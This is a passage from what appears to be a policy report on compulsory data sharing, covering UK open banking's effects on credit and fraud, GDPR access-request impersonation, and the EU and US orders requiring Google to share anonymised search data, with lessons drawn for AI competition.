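For ordinary consumers the evidence is weaker. In the 2020 survey, people who used open banking for credit were more than ten percentage points more likely to have a credit card, and also more likely to have a personal loan. They were not more likely to have a student loan or to use a pawnbroker, neither of which depends on bank data. People who used the advice services knew more about money. But the survey covered each person only once, so it can't show whether open banking caused these differences. Someone who wants a loan may sign up for open banking to get one, and someone who is good with money may be more interested in budgeting apps.

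### Why a borrower can lose by keeping data private

Open banking requires each customer's consent, but it can still raise loan rates for people who don't take part.

In a simple example, safe borrowers have a 2% chance of default and risky borrowers have a 10% chance. A lender loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults, and pays nothing for the money it lends. If a share *p* of borrowers default, the lender breaks even at the interest rate *r* where (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) = 1, so *r* = *p*/(1 − *p*). If the lender priced each group separately, safe borrowers would pay 0.02/0.98, or about 2.0%, and risky borrowers would pay 0.10/0.90, or about 11.1%. A lender that could not tell them apart, and served equal numbers of both, would face a 6% default rate and need to charge about 6.4%.

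Now suppose one bank can tell safe borrowers from risky ones because it holds their accounts. It can offer a safe borrower 6% and expect to earn nearly £4 on every £100 it lends. If an outside lender advertises 6.4% to everyone, the safe borrowers stay with the bank and the risky ones go to the outsider, which then loses about £4 on every £100. This problem, which economists call adverse selection, can keep lenders out of a market even if they could serve the safe borrowers more cheaply.

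Open banking lets safe borrowers show their accounts to outside lenders, and competition can then push their interest rate down towards 2.0%. But borrowers who don't share their accounts now look riskier, and their rate depends on how many safe borrowers remain among them.

| Safe borrowers who share | Break-even rate for them | Break-even rate for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| None | No separate rate | 6.4% |
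| Half | 2.0% | 7.9% |
| Nine in ten | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| All | 2.0% | 11.1% |

In the middle rows, a safe borrower who values her privacy pays several times what her own risk would justify. Risky borrowers also pay more than the 6.4% they would have paid before. Risky borrowers pay less when many safe people dislike sharing their data, because lenders then cannot assume that someone who keeps her data private is risky.

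Babina and colleagues built a fuller model with many borrowers, established banks and newcomers. Each borrower compares the offers she expects if she shares with the offers she expects if she does not. She shares if

*U*(share) − φ + *e*₁ > *U*(private) + *e*₂

where *U* is the value of the offers, φ is the average dislike of sharing in that society, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ stand for differences between individuals. Newcomers pay a fixed cost to enter, and keep entering until the last one only just covers it. If many safe borrowers share, lending becomes more profitable for outsiders and more of them enter. Everyone then has more lenders to choose from, including people who keep their data private.

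Whether a risky borrower gains depends on which effect is larger. Babina and colleagues set the model's parameters using earlier estimates for American mortgages, the use of open banking in the British survey, and the rise in fintech investment. In the model, about 60% of the lowest-risk borrowers shared their data, and almost none with medium or high risk did. All groups of borrowers gained on balance, but this depended on φ, people's attachment to privacy. When φ fell below about 85% of the level estimated for the UK, refusing to share revealed too much about a borrower's risk, and some borrowers were worse off.

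The finding that everyone gains deserves some caution. The rise in fintech investment was an input to the model, so the results are not independent evidence that open banking attracts new lenders. The model also assumes that borrowers benefit from a wider variety of lenders even when their interest rate goes up, and someone who cares only about the rate might disagree.

In *Open Banking* (2023), He, Huang and Zhou use a model to show that data sharing can instead leave all borrowers worse off and raise lenders' combined profits, even when every borrower is free to refuse to share their data. In the model, a bank with good data competes with a fintech that is better at analysing data. Competition is fiercest when the two can judge borrowers about equally well. If the fintech also gets the bank's data, it may become the better judge. The bank then fears that it will win only the borrowers the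 fintech has turned down, so it competes less hard and the fintech can charge more.

The two models differ largely because Babina and colleagues allow more lenders to enter, while He, Huang and Zhou focus on competition between a bank and a single fintech. If several strong newcomers enter, competition among them can remove the advantage that any one of them gets from the data. Who receives the data would also matter in AI, because giving chat data to a company that already leads in chips or distribution could strengthen it further.

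In Nam's German data, applicants with worse credit were more willing to share their account data. This need not contradict the lending example, because Nam measured risk by credit score, while the models deal with the risk that a credit score leaves out. A person with a poor score and a steady salary has good reason to show a lender her account. Applicants who shared were also more likely to get a loan, and paid lower rates. These findings are encouraging for people like her, but they do not rule out harm to someone whose account would look worse than their score.

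This problem largely disappears when firms use the data to improve a product rather than judge the customer. A budgeting app does not charge people more because they refused to share their data with another app, and in Babina and colleagues' model every group benefits from this use. The problem can also arise outside lending, since landlords increasingly use bank data to screen tenants, and a person who refuses to share it may lose the chance to rent a home.

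### Did the big banks shrink?

Open banking can bring in many firms without making a market much less concentrated. In the invented market from earlier, four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the HHI is 3,000. If ten newcomers each win 0.1 per cent of the business, taking it from the four in proportion to their size, the number of firms rises from four to 14 but the HHI falls only to about 2,940.

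In the UK, Open Banking Limited counted 145 authorised outside providers in January 2026, according to TechRepublic. That is considerable entry, but many of these firms do not try to replace a bank. A budgeting app reads data from a customer's existing bank account, and a payment app mostly competes with cards. Growth in connections is also weak evidence of a change in market shares, since a customer can connect her account to five apps and keep all her money at the same bank.

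The loans to British businesses are closer to real competition with banks, but Babina and colleagues counted a company as having a new lender whether it left its old one or added another. They did not measure how many companies switched completely or how much market share the banks lost. Their model predicts that the established banks' profits fall, but this is not a measurement of what happened to British banks.

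Sweeping could put some pressure on prices. If an app automatically moves spare money into a better savings account, a bank that pays almost no interest will lose deposits unless it raises its rate. But the published figures cover the number of transfers, not how much money moved or where it went. A person who sweeps £50 a month between two accounts at the same bank adds to the total but puts no pressure on that bank to raise its rate.

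British customers have also opened millions of accounts with newer banks such as Monzo and Starling, but it is unclear how much open banking contributed. Both had banking licences before the CMA's order took effect in 2018, and they attracted customers with their own accounts and apps. Being able to see their old account in the new app may have made it easier for some customers to try these banks, but nobody has separated that effect from the appeal of a better product.

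## Did opening up customer data lead to fraud and breaches?

In Britain, fraud accounts for a smaller share of open banking payments than of other online payments, but a slightly larger share of the money sent. Leaks of customer data are much harder to judge, because the official fraud figures cover payments and leave out apps that only read an account. Any verdict also depends on what open banking is compared with, since many customers were already sharing their bank data in a more dangerous way.

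### From passwords to tokens

A customer who gave a budgeting app her bank password let it do nearly everything she could do. The app needed only her balance and transactions, but it could also have tried to make payments or change her address. Her bank often couldn't tell whether the customer, the app or a thief was logging in. To stop one app, she had to change her password, which also cut off every other app.

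A screen-scraping app also had to store each password in a form it could recover, because it entered the real password at the bank each time. A well-run website stores only a scrambled version, which is enough to check a login but not to recover the original. Anyone who broke into the app's systems and could decrypt the passwords had working logins for many banks.

Customers also could not easily see how much data the app took. In 2021 the aggregator Plaid agreed to pay $58 million to settle an American lawsuit. Customers had accused it of collecting more bank data than their apps needed, through login screens that looked like their banks' own. Plaid denied wrongdoing.

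Open banking replaces the password with an access token, a long string of characters that serves as a digital key. The bank records what each token allows and refuses any other request. In the British scheme, the firm's software must also prove its identity with a cryptographic certificate, so a thief who copied only the token would struggle to use it.

| | Shared password | Open banking token |
|---|---|---|
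| What can the app do? | Almost anything the customer can do online | Only what she approved |
| Does the bank know who is asking? | Often not | Yes |
| How does she stop one app? | By changing her password, which stops them all | By cancelling that app's permission |
| What could a thief steal from the app? | Working logins and any data it has stored | Any data it has stored, and tokens with limited powers |
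| Can she recall data the app has already copied? | No | No, though the law may require the app to delete it |

Tokens do not limit what an app does with data it has already copied. The app may store the data carelessly or pass it to another company without the bank seeing. An aggregator adds another place where data can leak, and a serious failure there could expose customers of many banks and apps. Tokens also do not protect someone whom a criminal has tricked into approving the request.

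### Fraud that the customer approves

Delesalle and Davey (2026), in *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor*, describe a scam that uses open banking. The victim gets a message that seems to come from her bank or a well-known shop, warning her of a suspicious purchase and offering a refund. She follows a link to a fake website, which asks her to connect her bank account through a payment firm to receive the refund. She logs in and approves what she thinks is the refund, but it is a payment to the fraudster.

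Banks call it authorised fraud when someone deceives a customer into approving a payment. The token works as designed in these cases, because the right customer approved the request. In unauthorised fraud, a criminal gets into the account and moves the money without the customer's approval. In the first quarter of 2026, authorised fraud affected 0.017% of open banking payments and unauthorised fraud 0.007%, so more than two-thirds of the cases were authorised fraud.

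### How common is the fraud?

Delesalle and Davey work for Open Banking Limited, which has an interest in the British scheme's reputation. Their data comes from eleven bank brands that handle more than 60% of open banking payments. In 2025, fraud accounted for 0.017% of these payments and 0.035% of their value. If the same rates held for all 351 million open banking payments that year, fraudsters made or induced about 60,000 payments worth roughly £47 million.

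For comparison, Delesalle and Davey combined industry-wide figures for fraud on online card purchases and bank transfers. Fraud made up 0.043% of these payments by number and 0.026% by value. The average fraudulent payment was £266, compared with £785 in open banking.

They suggest that open banking fraud looks worse when measured by value because people use open banking for larger payments, such as moving savings or investing, but their own figures fit this explanation poorly. The fraud rate by value, divided by the rate by number, equals the average fraud divided by the average payment. For open banking the ratio is 0.035/0.017, or about 2.1, so an average fraud of £785 implies an average payment of about £380. The same calculation gives about £440 for the comparison group. Open banking payments were no larger on average than the comparison group's, but the fraudulent ones were about twice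 the size of the average open banking payment.

The comparison group is imperfect, though, because it mixes small card purchases with bank transfers, some of them very large. Its fraud figures also leave out institutions that do not report to the trade body UK Finance, while its count of bank transfers includes every institution. That makes the industry's fraud rates look lower than they are, so open banking may compare better than it does in the published figures.

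The result also depends on the period. Open Banking Limited (2025) reported that in the first half of 2025, open banking had less fraud than the industry both by number (0.013% against 0.045%) and by value (0.020% against 0.027%). By the end of the year, open banking had more fraud by value than the industry. *OBL publishes JROC report financial crime within open banking journeys*, the company's summary of the first edition of these figures, had also reported slightly more fraud by value in open banking.

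Fraud has since risen, from 0.012% of open banking payments in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.024% a year later, close to its mid-2024 level. Most of the banks that Delesalle and Davey spoke to linked the increase to the growth of open banking. Growth can explain a larger number of frauds, but not why the share of fraudulent payments doubled.

The risk of fraud varies a lot by type of payment. In early 2026, fraud affected 0.026% of single payments but only 0.007% of variable recurring payments. Customers approve variable recurring payments once, within set limits, and use them for purposes that include moving money between their own accounts, known as sweeping. Some firms that start payments had fraud rates well above average, with no clear pattern by size or type of product. A firm could also have a high rate at one bank and a normal rate at others. Delesalle and Davey treat these observations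 about individual firms as anecdotal.

### Why the European figures do not settle it

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, put total payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) at €4.2 billion in 2024. It gives fraud rates for cards and for bank transfers, but does not give a separate rate for transfers that customers started through open banking.

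| Payments | Period | Fraud by number | Fraud by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK open banking | 2025 | 0.017% | 0.035% |
| UK online cards and bank transfers | 2025 | 0.043% | 0.026% |
| European cards, online and in shops | 2024 | 0.015% | 0.033% |
| All European bank transfers | 2024 | 0.002% | 0.001% |

The 35-fold difference in the last row overstates how risky open banking is compared with an ordinary transfer, because the European total includes companies' very large payments to each other, which add a lot of money but little fraud. French figures suggest how large this effect is. The French payment security observatory (OSMP) put fraud at about 0.0015% of the value of all transfers, but 0.041% for instant transfers, in its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). British open banking payments also travel mostly over an instant payment system, and their fraud rate of 0.035% is close to the French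 rate for instant transfers.

Deception is also a growing problem outside open banking. In France it accounted for €516 million of fraud in 2025, a little over 40% of the total and double its share four years earlier. Across Europe, the EBA attributed about three-quarters of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2024 to manipulation of the payer.

European regulators have tried to measure open banking fraud separately. The EBA (2022) described the fraud data on payments started by open banking firms as "particularly poor and often implausible", and suspected that the firms were not following the reporting rules. That data covered 2019 and 2020, so the reporting may have improved since. The ECB (2025) now lists a half-yearly series on fraud in these payments, which could eventually allow a proper comparison with other transfers.

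### Breaches are harder to count

A customer usually notices when £785 leaves her account, but she may never find out that someone has copied three years of her transactions, because her balance stays the same.

European and British privacy law requires a company to report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to harm the people concerned. The company has to tell those people only if the risk to them is high. Regulators do not normally publish each notification, so a small number of known breaches at open banking firms could mean good security or just little publicity. Published yearly counts of breaches and affected customers at these firms would help distinguish the two.

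One well-documented breach happened in the United States, which had no open banking scheme in force. In July 2020, the finance app Dave, which connected to customers' bank accounts, confirmed that hackers had stolen records on about 7.5 million users. The hackers got in through a software supplier that Dave no longer used, not through a bank or an aggregator. They took names, birth dates and scrambled passwords for the app, but Dave said they did not get bank account numbers or transaction records. A regulator that checked only the companies receiving bank data directly would have missed the supplier.

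### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known misuse of shared customer data involved voluntary sharing, not a mandate. Until 2015, Facebook let outside apps collect information about the people who installed them and, in many cases, about those people's friends. It did this because popular apps made Facebook more useful.

Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, used this access for a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people agreed to install it, but Facebook estimated that it collected data on up to 87 million. Kogan passed data from the app to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign.

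Facebook's terms banned such transfers, but the company did little to check what developers did with the data. When a newspaper reported the transfer in December 2015, Facebook asked for the data to be deleted and accepted written assurances that it had been. The full scale became public only in 2018. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a wider US privacy case.

Open banking rules would have blocked some of this. A regulator has to authorise whoever receives the data, and a customer cannot approve access to her friends' accounts. But other people are only partly protected, since her bank statement also names those who have sent her money. An authorised firm could also pass the data on, and the regulator would still have to find out that it had done so.

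### When the wrong person asks

Data portability needs a reliable way to check the identity of the person requesting the data. Open banking has one, because customers log in at their own bank. Under the GDPR, though, people can request their data from almost any organisation, including shops and data brokers where they have no account to log in to.

Pavur and Knerr (2019), in *GDPArrrrr*, tested whether an impostor could exploit this. With Knerr's consent, Pavur wrote to about 150 organisations in her name from a Gmail address he had created. He started with only her name, phone number and email addresses, which a stranger could have found or guessed, and later added details from the first replies.

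The letter asked for all the personal data the organisation held. It hinted at a data breach so that the recipient might fear a complaint. It offered proof of identity only through a secure website, which many organisations did not have. The law added to the pressure, because organisations had one month to respond and could face large fines if they didn't.

Slightly more than half of the organisations held data about Knerr. Around a quarter of those, or roughly 20, sent sensitive information without checking who had asked for it. Another 15% asked only for proof of identity that Pavur and Knerr thought an impostor could easily steal or forge. About 40% asked for something this attacker could not provide, most often a login or a message from the email address on the account. A few misread the letter and deleted her account.

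Pavur obtained more than 60 pieces of information, including Knerr's US Social Security number, ten digits of her bank card number and a record of several years of her train journeys. A security company that collects leaked passwords sent him some of hers, which still worked on at least ten accounts, including one at a bank. A British rail company first asked for a copy of her passport but accepted a postmarked envelope after some negotiation.

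The test involved a single victim and an informal choice of organisations, so it can't give a reliable failure rate for companies in general. Other researchers have had very different results. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy laws, cites one test in which impostors succeeded in 10 of 14 attempts and another in which they succeeded in 15 of 55. Checking identity doesn't always keep the data safe, either. *GDPR* (2020), a study of genuine requests, found that some companies verified the person carefully and then sent the data in an insecure email.

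The largest companies in Pavur and Knerr's test did well, as did industries used to handling sensitive data. Charities and medium-sized organisations made about 70% of the mistakes. The large companies' results are mildly reassuring about the big chatbot providers, which can ask users to log in before exporting their chats. A law that extended the same duty to every small AI company might lead to more mistakes.

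### What carries over to AI

The closest parallel to open banking in AI is moving a user's chats from one service to another. The user could log in with her old provider and approve a token that lets the new one read her conversations but not change her account. Regulators could vet the recipients, but they would need to assume that some users will approve requests they don't understand. A chat history may contain medical questions or an employer's secrets, and nobody can undo their disclosure the way a bank can refund a payment.

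With paid API access, as with payments, vetting a firm does not vet its customers. Fraudsters have used authorised payment firms, and a criminal could similarly use a product that a respectable start-up had built on a leading developer's model. British banks and payment firms have run a pilot in which the payment firm tells the bank the purpose of each payment and how well it knows the merchant. The pilot found that this helped to identify fraud and reduced false alarms. An AI start-up could likewise tell the developer what its product does and flag suspicious users, though it might not want to reveal so much to a competitor.

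Lawmakers also have to decide who pays for any harm. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to refund customers who were tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving institutions sharing the cost. This gives both a reason to look for fraud. A developer that had to sell access to its model would have less reason to look for misuse if it paid nothing for the resulting harm. If it had to pay for all of it, it would try to keep out risky customers, and perhaps competitors too.

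Refunds are less common elsewhere. According to the EBA, European customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024, compared with 38% for cards. But even a victim who gets nothing back has lost a fixed amount, and the bank can block the next payment. The damage has no such limit when someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, and the victims may have no contract with anyone involved.

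The analogy is weakest for model weights. Payment systems can tolerate frequent failures because each one is small and separate, whereas a single theft puts a model's weights permanently out of its developer's control. Suppose a law gave the weights to 20 vetted companies, and each had an independent 1% chance of losing them in any year. The chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, in the first year and about 63% over five years. The 1% is invented, but at any rate above zero, the risk would grow with the number of companies and years.

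## What do the orders to share Google's search data show?

A US court and the European Commission have both ordered Google to share records of what people search for and click on. Chatbot makers such as OpenAI can apply for the data, so these orders are the closest existing example of bulk data sharing that benefits AI companies. They also show that the details of a mandate matter a great deal. Google has had a legal duty to share this data in Europe since March 2024, but only one customer signed up for it in the first two years. The first delivery under the stricter European rules of 2026 is not due until January 2027.

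### Why clicks improve a search engine

Someone who types "jaguar" may mean the animal or the car. If most earlier users who typed it clicked on pages about cars, the search engine can put those pages first. If many clicked on nothing and then typed "jaguar animal", it can suggest that search. An engine with more users collects more of these clues.

In its decision, the Commission put Google's global share of search at around 90% and Microsoft Bing's at around 5%, according to PPC Land, an online advertising trade publication that reviewed the text. The Commission called the resulting gap in data a considerable barrier to entry.

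The gap matters most for rare queries. A small search engine gets many searches for the weather, but it may never have had one for a hinge for a particular old dishwasher. Rare queries are also very common as a group. Over 13 months, between 80% and 90% of queries worldwide were each entered by only one user. A rival can also learn from Google's data which pages to collect. Many large websites admit only a few of the programs that copy pages for search engines, but nearly all admit Google's.

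Chatbots need search to answer questions about events that happened after the language model was trained, such as a train strike that began this morning. The chatbot's software turns the user's question into search queries, fetches some of the pages it finds and adds their text to the model's input. The model then writes an answer based on that text. This process, called grounding, works badly if the search finds the wrong pages.

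Many chatbots and small search engines buy their results from a larger engine. This arrangement, known as syndication, can be risky for the buyer. In August 2025 Microsoft closed the service through which many firms bought Bing's results, and the replacement cost 40% to 483% more. One unnamed company told the Commission that it was building its own engine to handle about 80% of its traffic.

The Commission argues that ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's chatbot have innovative language models, but that Google's chatbots are better at finding web content because they use data from Google Search. The Commission wants to stop Google's lead in search from becoming a lead in chatbots.

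### The first programme and its one customer

Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires Google to give other search engines data on rankings, queries, clicks and views, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Google must anonymise any personal data about the people who searched. It opened a licensing programme the day before the duty took effect.

Every three months, buyers received a file with the number of clicks on each result and its average position. The information was on average four and a half months old. To protect privacy, Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. It also removed figures for results that fewer than five users had seen.

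Together these thresholds removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, but only 30% to 40% of all searches. (The decision gives ranges because Google treats the exact figures as business secrets.) To see how both can be true, suppose 60 people type "weather" and 40 others each type something different. A filter that keeps only "weather" removes 40 of the 41 unique queries, or 98%, but only 40% of the searches. Most of the remaining data covers queries that a small search engine already has data on.

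A full quarterly file cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the buyer's revenue, and the only licensee bought just a small sample. The data was also old and incomplete, and Google did not accept chatbots as search engines, so it is hard to say which problem deterred buyers most.

After two years of talks, the Commission opened formal proceedings in January 2026 and issued a binding decision on 16 July, along with a separate one on Android phones. The search data decision specifies how Google must comply, but it does not find that Google broke the law and imposes no fine.

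### Who can get the data, and what for

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers about the decision, confirms that chatbots with a search function qualify. Google had argued that these chatbots were virtual assistants, but the Commission replied that the part that searches the web does the same work as any other search engine.

An applicant must have offered search in the EU for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Either way, it needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT, with a declared 159 million, easily exceeds that. Google can reject firms that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses a serious security risk.

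Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a legal commentary broadly favourable to the decision, criticises both parts of this test, because governments normally judge foreign control themselves, using intelligence that Google does not have, and because the financial condition could exclude a technically excellent newcomer with little money.

| | Google's first programme | July 2026 decision |
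|---|---|---|
| Chatbots with search | Excluded | Included |
| Unique queries removed | 90–100% | 10–20% |
| Form of the data | Quarterly totals | Individual searches, in daily batches |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
| Location of the user | Country | Usually a region of 150,000–800,000 people |
| Basis of the price | Buyer's revenue and number of queries | Cost of sharing, plus a limited return |
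| Longest access | Three years | Five years |

The new data also describes behaviour in more detail, including how long a user looked at the results and whether she came back after clicking on one. It covers advertisements too, though without their web addresses. The decision gives an example of why a rival would want the advertising data. Suppose that 70% of people who type "odm" click on an advertisement about hockey results, 10% on an ordinary link about hockey and 20% on an ordinary link about manufacturers. A rival that saw only the ordinary links would wrongly conclude that most people meant manufacturers.

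Recipients can use the data only to improve search. They can use it to train systems that rank pages or find sources for a chatbot, but not the chatbot's underlying general-purpose language model. They also cannot look up Google's results in the data and show them to users. Each recipient gets access for at most five years, a limit meant to encourage recipients to develop their own technology.

The line between a chatbot's search and the chatbot itself may be hard to enforce. A company could train a model on the data to write better search queries, and that model might also help with other tasks. The decision partly addresses this by requiring recipients to keep records of every model they train on the data. They must also test each model before release to make sure it does not repeat searches from the dataset.

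Before receiving any data, a company must pay for an independent audit of its security and its plans to develop search. It must have another audit within six months and one every year after that, and the Commission can order more.

### How the anonymisation works

Google must process each day's searches in four steps.

It first removes account names, IP addresses and other direct identifiers, along with the exact time of each search. Times can help identify people. Wolters Kluwer notes that researchers identified people in a supposedly anonymous set of Netflix ratings by comparing its dates with those of public ratings on IMDb, a film website.

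Google then splits each query into pieces. Most pieces are single words, but a full name, a street address or a phone number counts as one piece. Google deletes the query unless every piece appeared in searches by more than 50 signed-in users in Europe over 13 months. It could therefore keep "vegan bakery leuven sunday" even if only one person ever typed it, whereas the old rule required 30 people to type the same four words. Google would almost always delete a query with a private person's name and home address. It would keep Kylian Mbappé's name, because the rule protects people who search, while ordinary privacy law covers the people they search for. Google also deletes roughly the longest 5% of queries in each language.

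The third step requires at least 1,000 signed-in users to have searched that day with the same combination of location, language and device type. If there are too few in a region, Google reports only the country, and if there are still too few, it deletes the search. Privacy researchers call this *k*-anonymity, where *k* is the minimum number of people who must share the same details. According to the European Commission, 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000.

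Finally, Google may link no more than three searches by the same person, and only if they clearly belong together, such as when the person clicks on a corrected spelling. Longer chains can reveal who someone is, as happened after AOL published search logs in 2006 with a code in place of each user's name. One user's searches included a local landscaper, a surname and the name of a housing development, which together were enough to identify her.

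Contracts add further protection by requiring recipients to delete the data after 13 months, never try to identify anyone, and keep the data in an isolated system where nobody can combine it with other records.

### Could someone still identify the users?

In April 2026 Google told Politico that its security team had linked searches in the proposed dataset to named people in less than two hours. Some of the searches revealed sensitive details, such as a pregnancy.

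According to PPC Land, the Commission replied that the two-hour figure leaves out most of the effort. Google used 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a lot of computing power, and tested for at least two months. But some of that work came after Google made the claim, so it does not prove that the first identifications took much longer than Google said.

The Commission's better objection is that Google presented carefully chosen worst cases and did not show a serious weakness. In the Commission's view, a serious weakness would let an attacker do at least one of three things: find a chosen person's searches, identify who made randomly chosen searches, or identify large numbers of people by fairly simple means. Google's cases do not measure the average user's risk, but someone whose pregnancy becomes known has still been harmed, even if the attack would fail on nearly everyone else.

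In one week of European data, Google also found about 2,400 searches that contained both a name and an exact address. The Commission considers such searches extremely rare, given the size of the dataset. At the same rate, a recipient holding 13 months of data would have about 135,000 of them. But Google counted these searches without applying the 50-user rule, which would probably delete most of them.

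Two outside experts tested the measures for the Commission by trying to link separate searches to the same person. In one experiment, a language model suggested which searches belonged together, and the experts examined the five most sensitive of 30,000 possible groups. Many of the links were wrong, and none of the correct ones directly identified anyone. Five is a small sample, although these groups were the most likely to cause problems.

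A second experiment measured how often such links were right. In a group of 1,000 searches, the success rate for linking two searches on similar topics was as low as 10%, and for unrelated topics it was close to that of guessing. Nearly identical searches were much easier to link. The experts' report at first put their success rate at 20% in a group of 5,000, but Google pointed out that the correct figure was about 50%. The mistake is probably not very important, because two nearly identical searches reveal little more than one, and links between unrelated searches exposed the AOL users. Google also complained that the tests concentrated on English and on searches made on the same day.

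Both sides ran their tests before the rules were final. The April draft required groups of only 50 users, while the final decision requires 1,000 and limits linked searches to three. Google's attack may therefore overstate the remaining danger, and an independent test of the finished dataset would be more useful than either side's results. The Commission has said it may change the anonymisation rules in response to such tests.

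Wolters Kluwer considers the final version a clear improvement but sees two remaining gaps. First, a search made entirely of common words can still be unique. If a woman mentions her job, her illness and her village choir in one query, each word may pass the 50-user test while the whole query describes only her. The group of 1,000 does not help, because it hides her location and device, not her words. Second, a determined intruder could break the contract and compare the data with outside records.

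Google also says the GDPR requires anonymisation to make identification practically impossible before the data leaves its systems, while the Commission counts the contracts and audits as part of the protection. Wolters Kluwer disagrees with the Commission's narrower reading of anonymisation and doubts that a competition law can set a lower standard than the GDPR.

The public consultation is a poor guide to what independent experts think. According to the decision, Google contacted more than 60 outside parties to encourage them to respond and confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part.

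### Why chats would be harder to share

This method suits search because most queries are short and each is useful alone. A conversation with a chatbot can run to thousands of words and often describes the user's life. The filters for long queries and rare words would delete a lot of it. Splitting the rest into three-message pieces would remove much of what a developer wants to learn, such as how a user reacts when an answer fails to solve her problem.

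The Commission was cautious about making Google share chatbot conversations. Google must include searches from AI Mode, its chatbot-like version of search, but only the first query of each session. The Commission also regards Gemini as a way of using Google Search, but left the sharing of Gemini's data to later talks. A law that made OpenAI or Anthropic share their chat logs would have to solve the problem of sharing whole conversations, which this decision mostly avoids.

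### What should the data cost?

Google wanted a price based on the data's value to the buyer, as is common when companies license patents. But there is no ordinary market for this data, so the value depends heavily on which products it is compared with. Google used products such as syndicated results and surveys of people's searches, and calculated totals of up to $25 billion. The Commission objected that syndication is a different product, sold by very few companies, and that its price probably reflects their market power.

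Google can charge what it costs to prepare, store and send the data, plus a return on the capital this requires. It cannot charge for the cost of building its search engine. The Commission reasons that Google collects the data anyway and already earns money from it. Google may add a margin if it shows that this income does not cover the cost of collection, or if the buyer is also a very large company. It may never charge this margin to small and medium-sized firms.

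Even a price based on cost can be high if few companies split that cost. If the shared work costs €10 million a year and serving each recipient costs another €100,000, ten recipients would each pay €1.1 million, but two would each pay €5.1 million. Because recipients split the shared costs equally, a small search engine might pay about as much as a large one, whereas Google's old prices rose with the buyer's revenue. Google must announce the actual price by January 2027.

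Wolters Kluwer warns that another side effect is to give Google good reason to delay or to make the data less useful, because Google will earn almost nothing from the data and sharing it will strengthen its competitors. A patent owner who earns a good fee from each licence, by contrast, wants more customers. The decision gives rivals no temporary access while the price is under discussion.

The same pricing rule might work for chat logs, which AI companies also collect in the course of their business. The rule would be much harder to justify for a model, because the price would leave out the cost of training.

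### The American order

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside results. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reports that his September 2025 remedies order requires Google to share data and syndicate its search results. The order also bans, for six years, exclusive contracts to distribute Google Search, Chrome and the Gemini app.

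Under the judgment, only "qualified competitors" can benefit. They must meet security standards, accept audits, show that they plan to invest in competing with Google, and not endanger national security. The federal and state governments that brought the case decide who qualifies, with advice from a technical committee. In Europe, Google makes the first check against fixed criteria.

The American order covers some of the information in Google's index of web pages and data on users' searches and clicks, but no advertising data. The European decision covers data on how users behave around advertisements, but not the index. Another important difference is that only the American order includes syndication, which lets a newcomer answer searches with Google's results while it builds its own engine. Under both, the price of the data depends on the cost of providing it.

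Generative AI companies can also qualify for the data in the United States. In its appeal, Google argues that Mehta went too far by including them, according to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). The US rules on training AI with the data are less settled than Europe's. In a May court filing, the US Department of Justice (2026) said the technical committee plays a large role in matters including the data-sharing licences and how often Google must provide user data. The wording of those licences will probably determine how far a chatbot maker can train on the data.

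Google asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing and syndication during its appeal. He refused on 7 May 2026, mainly because it was too early to judge the harm. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) quotes him saying that nobody yet had a "concrete point of reference" for the harm. *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties* (Perlman, 2026) explains that Google can ask again once a competitor is lined up for access. The refusal therefore does not mean Mehta considers the sharing safe.

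The details were still in dispute that autumn, when Google told the court that the governments were demanding measures beyond the original order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### Both orders are under appeal

On 29 September 2026, Google challenged the European decision in the EU court in Luxembourg and asked the court to suspend the order while the case is pending, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Google said in a statement that the order would force it to share people's private search history "without sufficient anonymization" (quoted in Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, 2026).

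In Washington, both sides have appealed. Google wants the court to overturn the finding that it holds an illegal monopoly, which would remove the basis for the remedy. The governments want to keep that finding but stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). They evidently doubt that sharing data will be enough if Google can still pay for the best position on people's phones. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December. No ruling on either appeal had appeared by early December 2026.

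Unless the Luxembourg court steps in, Google must start sharing the new data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). That will be almost three years after the duty took effect. Nobody can yet measure either order's effect on market shares, and measuring it later will not be easy because chatbots are also changing how people search. Comparing rivals' growth in the EU with their growth in countries without such an order might help, unless the rivals use what they learn from the European data to improve their search everywhere.

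## Would shared data help competitors build better AI?

The case for sharing data is weaker for language models than for search engines, where it is fairly clear how a record of clicks improves results. Newcomers can already get most of the public text they need, and each extra batch improves a model less than the last. Users' conversations have improved other companies' models in experiments, but mostly by small margins. Letting people take their own chats to another service may do more for competition than sharing training data, even though it gives no developer a large new dataset.

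### Which data do newcomers lack?

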